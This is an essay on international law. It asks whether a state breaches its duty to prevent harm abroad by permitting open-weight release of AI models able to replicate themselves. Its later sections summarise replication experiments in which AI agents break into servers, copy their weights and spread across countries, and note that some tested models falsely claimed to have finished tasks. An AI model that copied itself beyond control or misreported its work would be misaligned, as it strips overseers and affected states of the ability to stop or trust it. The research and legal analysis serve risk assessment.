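# Open-weight release of AI models able to replicate themselves, and the state's duty to prevent harm abroad

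## The question and the argument it rests on

Under international law, a state must take reasonable care that activities under its jurisdiction do not cause significant harm in other states. Lawyers have applied this rule mostly to environmental damage, such as pollution. Some AI developers now publish models that anyone can download and keep, and researchers have found in tests that some of these models can copy themselves from one computer to another. If such a model does damage abroad, the state that let the developer publish it may be responsible for allowing its release.

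In the standard case, a developer in State A publishes the weights of Model M, an AI model that can set up working copies of itself on new machines without human help. Publication breaks no law of State A, and the government does nothing to prevent it. Months later, copies of M spread through computers in State E and disable systems there, causing great harm. The question is whether State A, by allowing the release, broke its duty to prevent harm to State E.

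No court is known to have answered this question. International courts have ruled on the duty to prevent harm abroad, and scholars have begun to extend it to AI, but its application to a case like this one so far rests on legal argument.

### Weights, agents and replication

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. In training, the developer's computers adjust billions of them until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe them as the result of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who obtains the weights gets that result without paying for the training.

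Many of the best-known models are available only through the developer's servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on the company's computers. Because every request passes through those computers, the company can apply safeguards against harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. For example, CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

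An open-weight release gives users the model's weights. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper, telling CBS News that some companies control your dealings with the helper and others let you take it home. Once the model runs on a user's own hardware, the developer can't see requests or close the user's account. Users can also alter the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so open weights are less open than traditional open source. That matters to a scientist who wants to rebuild the model from scratch but hardly to State E, which can run and alter M with the weights alone.

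A language model on its own only returns text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and connects it to tools that let it act, such as a command line or a web browser. A program called the harness passes the model's instructions to the tools and the results back to the model, so that it can work through a long task step by step. In one experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a user sends a task to a model that has access to commands for managing a server cluster and to written guidance about them.

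Under the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later version of the same report, an agent replicates when it deploys "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. Downloading M is not replication in this sense, because it only copies the weights to a disk, where they sit unused.

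To replicate itself, an agent has to find a machine with enough processing power and memory, get access to it, copy the weights across (119 gigabytes for one tested model), install the software that runs them and start the new copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents do this by breaking into servers, and counted an attempt as a success only when the new copy answered requests. As a stricter test, they checked whether the copy could then attack another machine and install a further copy there.

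An agent can get a machine by breaking into one. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes another way, in which an agent earns money, keeps it in a cryptocurrency wallet that requires no verified human identity, and pays for its own computing. The paper also distinguishes reproduction from scaling. A company that starts fifty more instances of its model to meet demand is scaling, and it can turn them off when demand falls. In reproduction, each new copy runs independently and can make further copies.

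A replication-capable model is one that, when run as an agent, can without human help obtain computing power, install a working copy of itself there, and have the copy do the same. The definition concerns only ability. Air and colleagues likewise measured whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to do so unprompted. The difference between ability and tendency may matter little for State E, since a criminal can instruct M to spread.

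Replication matters to other states because copies can cross borders as easily as any other data, and because the usual remedies depend on someone controlling the machines. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), monitoring requests and shutting down servers become ineffective once a model can replicate reliably. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) deals with the legal problem of AI harms too large or too diffuse for any single state to regulate, judge or compensate.

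### The duty and the standard of care

The duty of prevention obliges a state to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control. In the standard case it falls on State A, the state of origin, because the developer publishes from there. According to *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), the duty covers harm from private and lawful activities, and "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The most important written version is the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The preamble records that a state's freedom to carry on or permit activities "is not unlimited". The duty binds states as custom, a practice that states generally follow and accept as law. The draft articles never became a treaty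 in force, though the General Assembly took note of them, according to a United Nations introduction to the text. In a 1998 draft commentary, the Commission explained that it preferred prevention to compensation because compensation often cannot restore the situation that existed before the accident.

Due diligence is the standard of care for judging whether a state has met the duty. The state must take the measures reasonably available to it, in proportion to the risk. This is an obligation of conduct, so State A must make the required effort but need not guarantee that no harm will follow. Coco and Dias describe a flexible standard that varies with a state's capacity, although every state must acquire the minimum governmental apparatus it needs to act at all. The required care rises with the danger, and even a small chance of disaster can bring an activity under the duty. A state must also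 keep up with scientific developments, so ignorance is not always a defence. Lawyers call what a state ought to have known, whether or not it did, constructive knowledge. On Coco and Dias's reading, a careless state breaks the duty only once damage has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it, which is why the standard case includes damage in State E.

Lawyers are still working out what due diligence is. The International Law Commission took up the subject only in 2025, according to its guide *Due diligence in international law*. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) called due diligence one of the most complex issues in the field.

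### The argument for breach

The case against State A has five premises.

1. The duty of prevention covers the publication of model weights.
2. Model M can replicate, and State A knew this or should have known it.
3. Publication ends most of the control that anyone could later have over M.
4. State A had reasonable and lawful means to stop the release or attach conditions to it, and did not use them.
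5. The release made a difference to the harm, of a kind that the law counts.

If all five premises hold, State A broke its duty to State E. State A needs to refute only one of them to defeat the argument in this form.

The closest published argument is probably in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). The paper finds a gap in the literature on whether states have an international obligation to address AI as a threat to human existence, and argues that they do. It derives the obligation from the human right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against grave or irreversible harm. But the paper addresses AI regulation in general and focuses on human extinction. It largely doesn't cover an outbreak that cripples hospitals in State E without affecting other countries, so the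 five premises need separate support.

The duty may not cover the publication of weights at all. The Commission confined its 2001 articles to physical uses of territory with physical effects across a border, and publishing a file fits that description poorly. Coco and Dias answer that the Commission drew this limit for practical purposes, that the duty is older than environmental law, and that state practice extends it to at least some non-physical harm. The duty's foundation is also open to doubt. In a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Penelope Ridings, whom the Commission appointed to report on due diligence, discussed whether there is any general customary obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states. The alternative is that due diligence only sets the standard for particular obligations that already exist.

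Even if the duty reaches this far, State A must have known, or had reason to know, that M could replicate, and this is hard to establish from the evidence. Air and colleagues gave each of their target servers a single weakness and no layers of defence, and they told the agent where to look. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, exploitable machines with suitable processors. State A can argue that such results show replication is possible but do not amount to a warning. State E can reply that, according to Völkerrechtsblog, the International Court of Justice agreed in its 2025 opinion on climate change that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks.

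Governments can still intervene after most dangerous activities have begun, for example by inspecting a licensed chemical plant and closing it if something goes wrong. Open-weight models, Özcan and colleagues write, come with "no undo button", because anyone can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely. If so, State A must take nearly all its precautions before publication, and promising to monitor what happens afterwards would achieve little. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If that is true of M, a court would have to consider what State A did after the release as well as before it.

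State A has to take only reasonable measures, and it may argue that none were available. In principle, it could have required tests, or made the developer withhold the weights until M passed them. Even some supporters of open release accept a condition of this sort. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. Governments can also want both openness and control, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's government as wanting both. Developers also respond to pressure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights.

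A state that is able to restrict the release of model weights may still lack a lawful way to do so. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, which the First Amendment to the United States constitution would protect. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. The Cato Institute, in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, considers restriction the greater risk at present because it would reduce innovation and liberty.

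Another claim is that the release changed nothing. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to that from models and tools already available. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2025 when it published the open-weight model gpt-oss, after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this baseline changes. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, and each of these becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. A release may also help defenders. More than 70 companies made that case in a July 2026 letter to policymakers, which CBS News describes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that he found the opposite at least as likely.

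Finally, other people's choices come between the release and the harm. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, sets out the principle that responsibility should fall on those who controlled the relevant choices, including the people who build a model into a product and the users who misuse it. On that principle, State A's permission is remote from the harm. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, also sees many actors contributing to the harm but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that because no single decision explains the harm, states should owe a continuous duty to anticipate and manage the risk. This is a proposal for reform, and a court judging State A today could decline to follow it.

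### Four variants of the standard case

Small changes in the facts can make the argument much stronger or weaker.

In the easy-test variant, M had replicated only in a laboratory before the release, on machines that the testers had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had seen it spread against ordinary defences. State A knew of this demonstration, and the parties will dispute whether it therefore knew of a danger.

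In the equal-model variant, another developer, perhaps in a third state, has already published a model that replicates as well as M. Whoever attacked State E used M but could have used the other model with the same result.

In the untested variant, there is no evidence about whether M could replicate, because neither the developer nor State A ever examined the question. State A truthfully says that it did not know. Its ignorance may excuse it, or may itself be a failure to take due care.

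In the stranger variant, someone with no connection to the developer or to State A downloads M, strips out its safeguards, trains it to replicate better and sets it loose. The developer never published the modified model that reaches State E, but the stranger could not have made it without M. Removing safeguards, at least, is common practice. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss from which users have removed them.

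## Whether the duty to prevent harm abroad covers publishing model weights

The argument against State A begins with the claim that the duty of prevention covers publishing a file. International courts developed the duty in disputes over sulphur fumes, naval mines, pulp mills and the climate. A model that copies itself does not closely resemble any of these, so the claim depends on how general the rule behind those decisions is.

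### How the courts built the duty

The Trail Smelter arbitration is the usual starting point. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, sulphur dioxide from a Canadian company's smelter damaged trees, soil and crops across the border in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that a state may not "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes fumes to injure another state. The injury had to be serious, and the evidence for it clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and ordered controls on its operation. It had little international precedent and relied partly on domestic rulings, including a Swiss one about a shooting range near a cantonal border. The word "permit" helps State E, because it covers a private business that the state merely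 tolerates. But the ruling concerned fumes, and applying it to software would take a good deal of analogy.

The Corfu Channel case concerned naval mines, not pollution. In October 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. The United Kingdom claimed that Albania had laid the mines or had connived with Yugoslavia in laying them. The International Court of Justice (1949) found neither claim proved, and the minelayers remained unknown. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania had known of the mines and had not warned the ships. The Court held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

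Albania denied knowing about the minelaying, and the Court did not presume otherwise. A state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew, or ought to have known, what others did there, and it does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control makes it hard for the victim to obtain direct evidence, the Court let the United Kingdom rely on inferences, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court drew these inferences from Albania's behaviour and from the site. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired in the direction of British cruisers in May 1946, yet after the explosions it neither investigated nor protested the mining of its waters. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the coast, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. When the Court's experts ran a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout post on a moonless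 night, observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

This judgment is quite useful to State E because the harm was not environmental and the people who caused it were never identified. However, the mines were in Albanian waters when they exploded, whereas the copies of M that disable State E's hospitals may be running on machines in State E or a third state. All that happened in State A was a lawful upload, so a court applying the judgment would have to treat the upload as the harmful use of State A's territory. The judgment also shows that the required measure can be as modest as a warning. The Court faulted Albania for not sending one in the almost two hours between sighting the warships and the first explosion.

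*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (International Court of Justice, 2010) concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to notify Argentina and negotiate first. The Court held that Uruguay had breached these procedural duties but not its substantive duties to protect the river, on which it found "no conclusive evidence" of a lack of due diligence (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). The Court also held that a state could not authorise a project while the treaty procedure was still running, since the negotiations would otherwise have no point. After the negotiating period expired, Uruguay could build at its own risk, and Argentina had no veto.

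The Court also said in that judgment that customary law requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from doing significant damage to another state's environment. The state must also assess the impact of industrial projects that may have a significant adverse effect across a border. By analogy, State A could be at fault for never having assessed M, even if State E couldn't show that State A had carelessly handled a known danger.

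The latest authority is the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion requested by the United Nations General Assembly. Advisory opinions do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but courts and governments treat them as strong evidence of the law. The Court applied the duty to the climate system, where the harm is global and builds up from countless sources, and rejected some states' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one state to another. It also referred to a general no-harm principle "from which the Court derived" the environmental duty, and cited *Corfu Channel*. That remark appears in a summary of participants' arguments, so it has less weight than a holding. But if the remark is right, the environmental duty is one application of a wider rule, and State E doesn't have to describe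 a hospital's computers as part of the environment.

### The standard and who applies it

Due diligence measures how well a state has performed an obligation that comes from another rule. In 2025 the International Court of Justice applied it to the customary duty of prevention and, separately, to commitments in the Paris Agreement to plan for a changing climate. In 2007 the Court had applied it to the duty to prevent genocide. In each case another rule determined what the state had to do, and due diligence determined how hard it had to try. If State E complains that State A was careless about AI, it therefore has to name the obligation that State A performed carelessly. Evidence of carelessness would not settle whether a general obligation of this kind exists, a question Penelope Ridings has raised.

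The Court held in 2025 that whether a significant risk exists, and what diligence requires in response, "should be determined objectively", so State A's own opinion that it did enough does not settle the matter. In practice an international court or tribunal would have to decide, and it could do so only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. Otherwise, State E would have to press its claim through diplomacy.

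In 2025 the Court also elaborated on the rule that a state must take more care when the danger is greater or the state has more means. A state must actively look for the information it needs to assess a danger. The Court expects states to use existing technology that can deal with a risk, taking cost into account. A state that lacks the means to obtain or act on scientific information may escape blame for failing to act, but limited means do not excuse undue delay or fully exempt a state. At a minimum, a state needs a working national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement that also applies to private operators. If the duty covers model weights and State A is one of the wealthy countries where large AI developers are based, nearly all of these factors count against it.

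The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", and State E would like the same standard applied to AI. Normally, the diligence required depends on each state's circumstances. The Court thought it could set a general level for the climate because the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had put the nature of the risk beyond dispute, and because the danger is urgent and every state contributes to it and suffers from it. Replicating models share some of these features, since copies can reach any connected country. But no findings about them are as widely accepted as the panel's, and only a few states host developers able to build such models. A court would probably judge State A by the ordinary, flexible standard, which could still be demanding if M was able to disable hospitals.

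The opinion also covers activities that are too small to matter by themselves, such as one factory's greenhouse gas emissions. The Court held that the combined acts of many states and companies can create a risk of significant harm, even where it is difficult to work out any one state's share, so states must assess cumulative effects. On this reasoning, State A could not escape the duty merely by showing that M was one release among many. The comparison has a limit, however, because greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, whereas the copies that struck State E all came from M.

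### Preventing what other people do

The International Court of Justice's fullest discussion of a state's duty to prevent harm by people outside its control is in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed the adult men of the Muslim community at Srebrenica. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which later became Serbia, had given those forces political, military and financial support. The Court held that the killings were not Yugoslavia's own acts, and that Yugoslavia was not an accomplice because Bosnia had not proved that Yugoslavia knew of the genocidal plan when it supplied the aid. But the Court also held that Yugoslavia had breached the Genocide Convention by failing to try to prevent the killings.

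Under the judgment, a state must use all means reasonably available to it, and it is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have helped. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, observes that the Court limited responsibility to manifest breaches and declined to define the obligation in more detail. If a court applied that threshold to AI, a state with an imperfect licensing system might well avoid responsibility. State A, which did nothing, would have less protection.

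How much a state must do depends first on its capacity to influence the people likely to cause the harm, which depends in turn on distance and on political and other links. Yugoslavia had closer ties to the Bosnian Serb leadership than any other state did. In the standard case, State A has great influence over the developer, who works under its laws, and perhaps none over the strangers who later download M. The judgment doesn't settle which of them should count, because the people Yugoslavia could influence were the killers themselves. State E needs a court to consider State A's influence over the developer.

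The Court held that a state may act only "within the limits permitted by international law", and did not mention limits in the state's own constitution. State A could rely on this passage if stopping the release would violate a human rights treaty, but it would need a different defence if the only obstacle were in its domestic law.

The Court regarded proof that Yugoslavia's best efforts would have failed as irrelevant to an obligation of conduct, and added that several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. It was enough that Yugoslavia had means available and manifestly refrained from using them. For the same reason, State A could not avoid responsibility by arguing that M would have leaked or spread whatever the state did.

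The duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, whereas an accomplice must know what is about to happen. The Court relied partly on a meeting in Belgrade on 14 July 1995, at which the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Milošević of his concern and pressed for access to the people of Srebrenica. Even a careless state breaches the duty only if the genocide takes place.

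State A's strong reply is that the International Court of Justice expressly confined its 2007 ruling to the Genocide Convention and declined to decide whether states have a general obligation to stop others from violating international law. But when the Court described the customary duty of prevention in 2025, it quoted its 2007 formula and replaced "genocide" with "[harm]". The obligation to use all reasonably available means now clearly applies outside the convention. The Court has not said whether the rules on influence and futile effort apply there too, although both follow fairly naturally from an obligation of conduct.

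### Whether the harm has to be physical

The International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". They cover harm to persons, property or the environment. If copies of M shut down a hospital's ventilators and patients die, that is harm to persons. A power surge that destroys a transformer is harm to property. It's less clear whether an attack that scrambles a hospital's records but leaves every machine intact harms property, because lawyers disagree about whether data is property. An outbreak as bad as the one in the standard case would probably do damage of all these kinds.

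The nature of the activity is a harder problem than the nature of the damage. In its commentary, the Commission explains that it chose the phrase "physical consequences" to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy, and that the consequences must flow from some physical quality of the activity. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the explosives will go off by accident, but not the possibility that the owner will use the weapons in a war, since storing them does not lead to that.

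On this reasoning, the articles would fit M best if it spread without anyone directing it, because the ability to replicate is a property of the thing published, just as explosiveness is a property of the stockpile. They would fit the stranger variant badly, because in that case a person chooses to turn M into a weapon. State A could also object that a file has no physical quality at all. State E's best answer is that article 1 applies the word "physical" only to the consequences. But the commentary is the usual guide to what the Commission meant, and a court that followed it closely would probably hold that the articles do not cover the release.

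That would not end State E's case, because Article 18 leaves customary law untouched. Coco and Dias have argued that the articles' limit to physical consequences was a practical choice about the scope of one project. The articles would still help a court decide what a careful state does. Under them, a state requires its prior authorisation for a risky activity and bases the decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. It notifies the states likely to be affected, waits up to six months for a reply and, if they ask, consults them about a solution that balances the interests on both sides.

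A state can require authorisation and an assessment for a model much as it does for a dam. But notification is awkward, because anyone can download the model and nearly every country is therefore likely to be affected. Six months is also a long wait when competitors may publish similar models within weeks, as Özcan and colleagues found after the release of gpt-oss.

### Cyber due diligence

Governments have been arguing for a decade about a version of the duty for computers. In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information and communications technology. The wording closely follows the Corfu Channel judgment, but the group presented this and its other norms as voluntary and non-binding.

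Several governments also think a binding rule exists. The Netherlands told its parliament in 2019 that it regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right, and Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Japan have also published statements treating it as a legal requirement in cyberspace. The Dutch wording does not quite fit the Court's use of due diligence as a measure of conduct. These governments probably mean the Corfu Channel obligation, with due diligence as its standard.

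The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel are not convinced that customary law imposes this duty in cyberspace. In 2021 the United Kingdom reasoned that states' description of the norm as non-binding shows that their practice has not yet produced a specific customary rule for cyberspace. The United States said the same year that it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to establish a general duty, and Israel had expressed similar doubts in 2020. New Zealand has described the question as unsettled. The US position matters a great deal because many of the leading AI developers are American. If State A is the United States, it can argue that no such rule exists and that, if one has formed, it objected throughout.

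Even a binding rule would fit the standard case poorly. The 2015 norm concerns internationally wrongful acts, which strictly speaking only states commit, so it may not cover a criminal who sets M loose. It also concerns the use of a state's territory, which suggests that it is about attacks launched from servers in State A. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, treats due diligence as binding but rejects a general duty to take precautions against attacks that nobody has yet identified. On that view, State A might have to shut down copies of M running on its territory without having had to examine the release.

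The voluntary norm may still affect the outcome indirectly. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the standards relevant to due diligence can come from non-binding as well as binding norms. If State E can establish the duty on some other basis, it can cite the norm as evidence of what governments expect from one another.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's argument from the right to life avoids the problem of physical consequences, because that right obliges a state to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. State A might reply that the threat is unproven, an objection the precautionary principle is meant to answer. Druzin and colleagues argue that this is a general principle of international law and so applies outside environmental disputes. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought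 that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but they accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability.

The legal status of precaution is less settled than this argument requires. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. The International Court of Justice called it an "approach or principle" in 2025 and held that, where it applies, it guides states in deciding how much care they owe under the duty of prevention. Precaution therefore makes an existing duty stricter but does not create one. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove its mill safe. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty but said it would not reverse the burden of proof. This is only a partial objection to Druzin and colleagues' argument, because they derive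 the duty itself from the right to life.

The right to life is harder to apply when the victims are in another country, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. The United Nations Human Rights Committee interpreted jurisdiction broadly in 2018, including people abroad whose right to life a state's activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The European Court of Human Rights was much stricter in 2024, when it rejected a climate claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries for lack of jurisdiction. State A would deny that it directly affected a patient in State E, because its connection to the patient runs through a private developer and whoever set M running.

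The argument also weakens as the threat gets smaller, because the danger to all humanity is what justifies acting on weak evidence. A state whose banks and factories were disabled without any deaths could not rely on a right to life. Precaution itself also has limits. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, its best-known statement, calls for "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Published weights fit the idea of irreversibility well, but State A would answer that a ban on open models is not cost-effective because it would sacrifice the research and competition they bring.

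### The route that fits the standard case

State E's best claim rests on the general customary duty, stated in Corfu Channel, not to let one's territory be used to injure other states. The environmental decisions, especially the 2025 opinion, supply the standard of care. The 2001 articles provide a model of the precautions a careful state takes, and precaution helps explain why State A could not wait for proof. If people died, State E could add a right-to-life claim, but its case shouldn't depend on one.

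This route requires a court to go further than any has yet gone. It would have to accept that the duty protects computers and the people who rely on them, which isn't a large step from protecting ships in the Corfu Channel. It would also have to accept that a state lets its territory be used for harm when it allows a lawful publication whose effects appear abroad. Trail Smelter supports this up to a point, since a lawful business caused damage across the border, but its fumes did so without anyone else's involvement.

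A court would probably accept both steps if M had killed patients or destroyed equipment after spreading largely by itself. It would be much more hesitant if the only damage was lost data, or if a stranger had first turned M into a weapon.

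## When a model can replicate on its own, and when a state should know it

Before State E can blame State A for the release, it must show that M could replicate when the developer published it, and that State A knew this or should have known. Experiments since 2024 have shown that several published models can install working copies of themselves on poorly protected computers. But none of these experiments showed copies spreading among defended machines, and State A will argue that only such evidence would have put it on notice.

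### The five stages of replication

To replicate, an agent must complete five stages: obtain the model's weights, obtain computing power, install a working copy, keep that copy running, and have the copy start the process again. These stages closely follow *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. *RepliBench* lists four abilities and treats repetition as part of installing copies.

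The first serious barrier to replicating a closed model is that an agent would have to steal its weights from the developer's servers. In the RepliBench tests, models had trouble getting weights past realistic security. Open release removes this barrier because anyone can download the weights. It also makes the weights easy to replace. In a few runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public website that hosts models, instead of copying it from the machine it was using, though the researchers had not suggested this.

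Publishing a model's weights doesn't supply the computing power to run it, but smaller models can run on more machines. The smaller models that Air and colleagues tested each ran on a single data-centre processor, which costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

The evidence is weakest on whether a copy can keep running while the machine's owner tries to regain control. UK AISI tests this only with simplified tasks. Air and colleagues ended their longest experiment while the last copy was still working, and nobody had tried to remove it.

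### Tests of the separate steps and of copying

Air and colleagues credit METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, with describing "rogue replication" in 2024 as a separate threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. At the time, developers mainly tested individual skills. OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that their models could do few of the sub-tasks needed for replication and judged the risk to be low.

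In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole task of copying themselves. They built agents from 32 models and gave each one ten attempts. They mainly chose open-weight models, because an agent that depends on a closed model stops working when the company turns off its server, however many copies of the agent exist.

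The researchers told each agent to replicate itself in a second computing environment and gave it login details for a service that would allocate one. They provided no written procedure and left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. An attempt succeeded if a separate copy was running and answered a greeting within the time limit, which was 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones.

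Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Two of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A model with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. More capable models generally succeeded more often, and no model that scored below about 39 on the public benchmark LiveBench succeeded. Pan and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations had failed to draw out what the models could do. However, they gave the agent access to the target, so the experiment did not test whether it could break in.

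RepliBench covers more steps but tests them separately. It has 20 families of tasks, such as opening a cloud-computing account or fooling an identity check. The best of the seven models UK AISI first tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on each of 15 families, and on 9 when given the hardest versions. This is a lenient measure, since a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. No model passed the identity check.

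UK AISI argues that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that a model that can do them all is able to. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a model cannot replicate than that it can. Even so, a poor result may understate a model's ability, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, and others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

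Scores have since risen quickly. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. They did best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping access to machines. The institute thought models of that time were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

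### Breaking in, copying and repeating

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran more than 1,000 experiments in which a model had to break into a computer and then copy itself. Their success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47, or 19%, not counting 77 other runs in which it refused. Size was a poor predictor of success. An older Qwen model with 35 billion parameters succeeded in none of its 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31.

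Closed models did better in some cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. But neither had access to its own weights, so each installed a copy of the larger Qwen model. Their results show how well a stronger model can do the task, and Air and colleagues use them to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do as they improve. Opus 4, which Anthropic released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of runs.

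Breaking in was often easier than replicating. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 of its runs but left a working copy in only six. When a willing agent failed after breaking in, Air and colleagues usually attribute the failure to the agent running out of working memory or the file transfer timing out. A better harness might fix such faults without changing the model, so a low replication rate with one harness doesn't establish the limit of what the model can do.

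Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could replicate again. In one series, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs when it attacked from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, and in 6% at the next step. In another, the agent had to start the next attack itself once the new copy worked, and this succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help, copies spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time.

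The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each test server had a single weakness, no defensive layers and a name the agent knew in advance. Each also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and had suitable processors, which only a small share of internet servers have. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would almost certainly attract attention.

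Air and colleagues accept that the transfers are visible but point out that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. This comparison only partly answers O'Reilly, because the median covers all kinds of intrusion, presumably including many that are much harder to notice.

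Models may also come to depend less on expensive processors. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that a model with 9 billion parameters could run on eight of the nine types of hardware tested, and that networks of poorly secured household devices could supply enough computing power for a fairly capable model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026) gives smart ovens and unbranded television boxes as examples. Copies on these devices would multiply slowly, doubling over days, but there would be no central point to shut down. Anthropic had not yet found a runaway replicator of any kind.

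In the same study, models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, could complete the whole process in a simplified test. These results are hard to reconcile with the 33% that Air and colleagues found for a model with 27 billion parameters, but the tests differed in their targets and probably in how much help the harness gave. A court would have to ask what a model did, on which machines and with what assistance, before finding that M could replicate.

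### Whether a model would try

In nearly all of these runs, the researchers told the model to replicate. The evidence that models are inclined to replicate without instruction is weaker. UK AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in models released up to October 2025.

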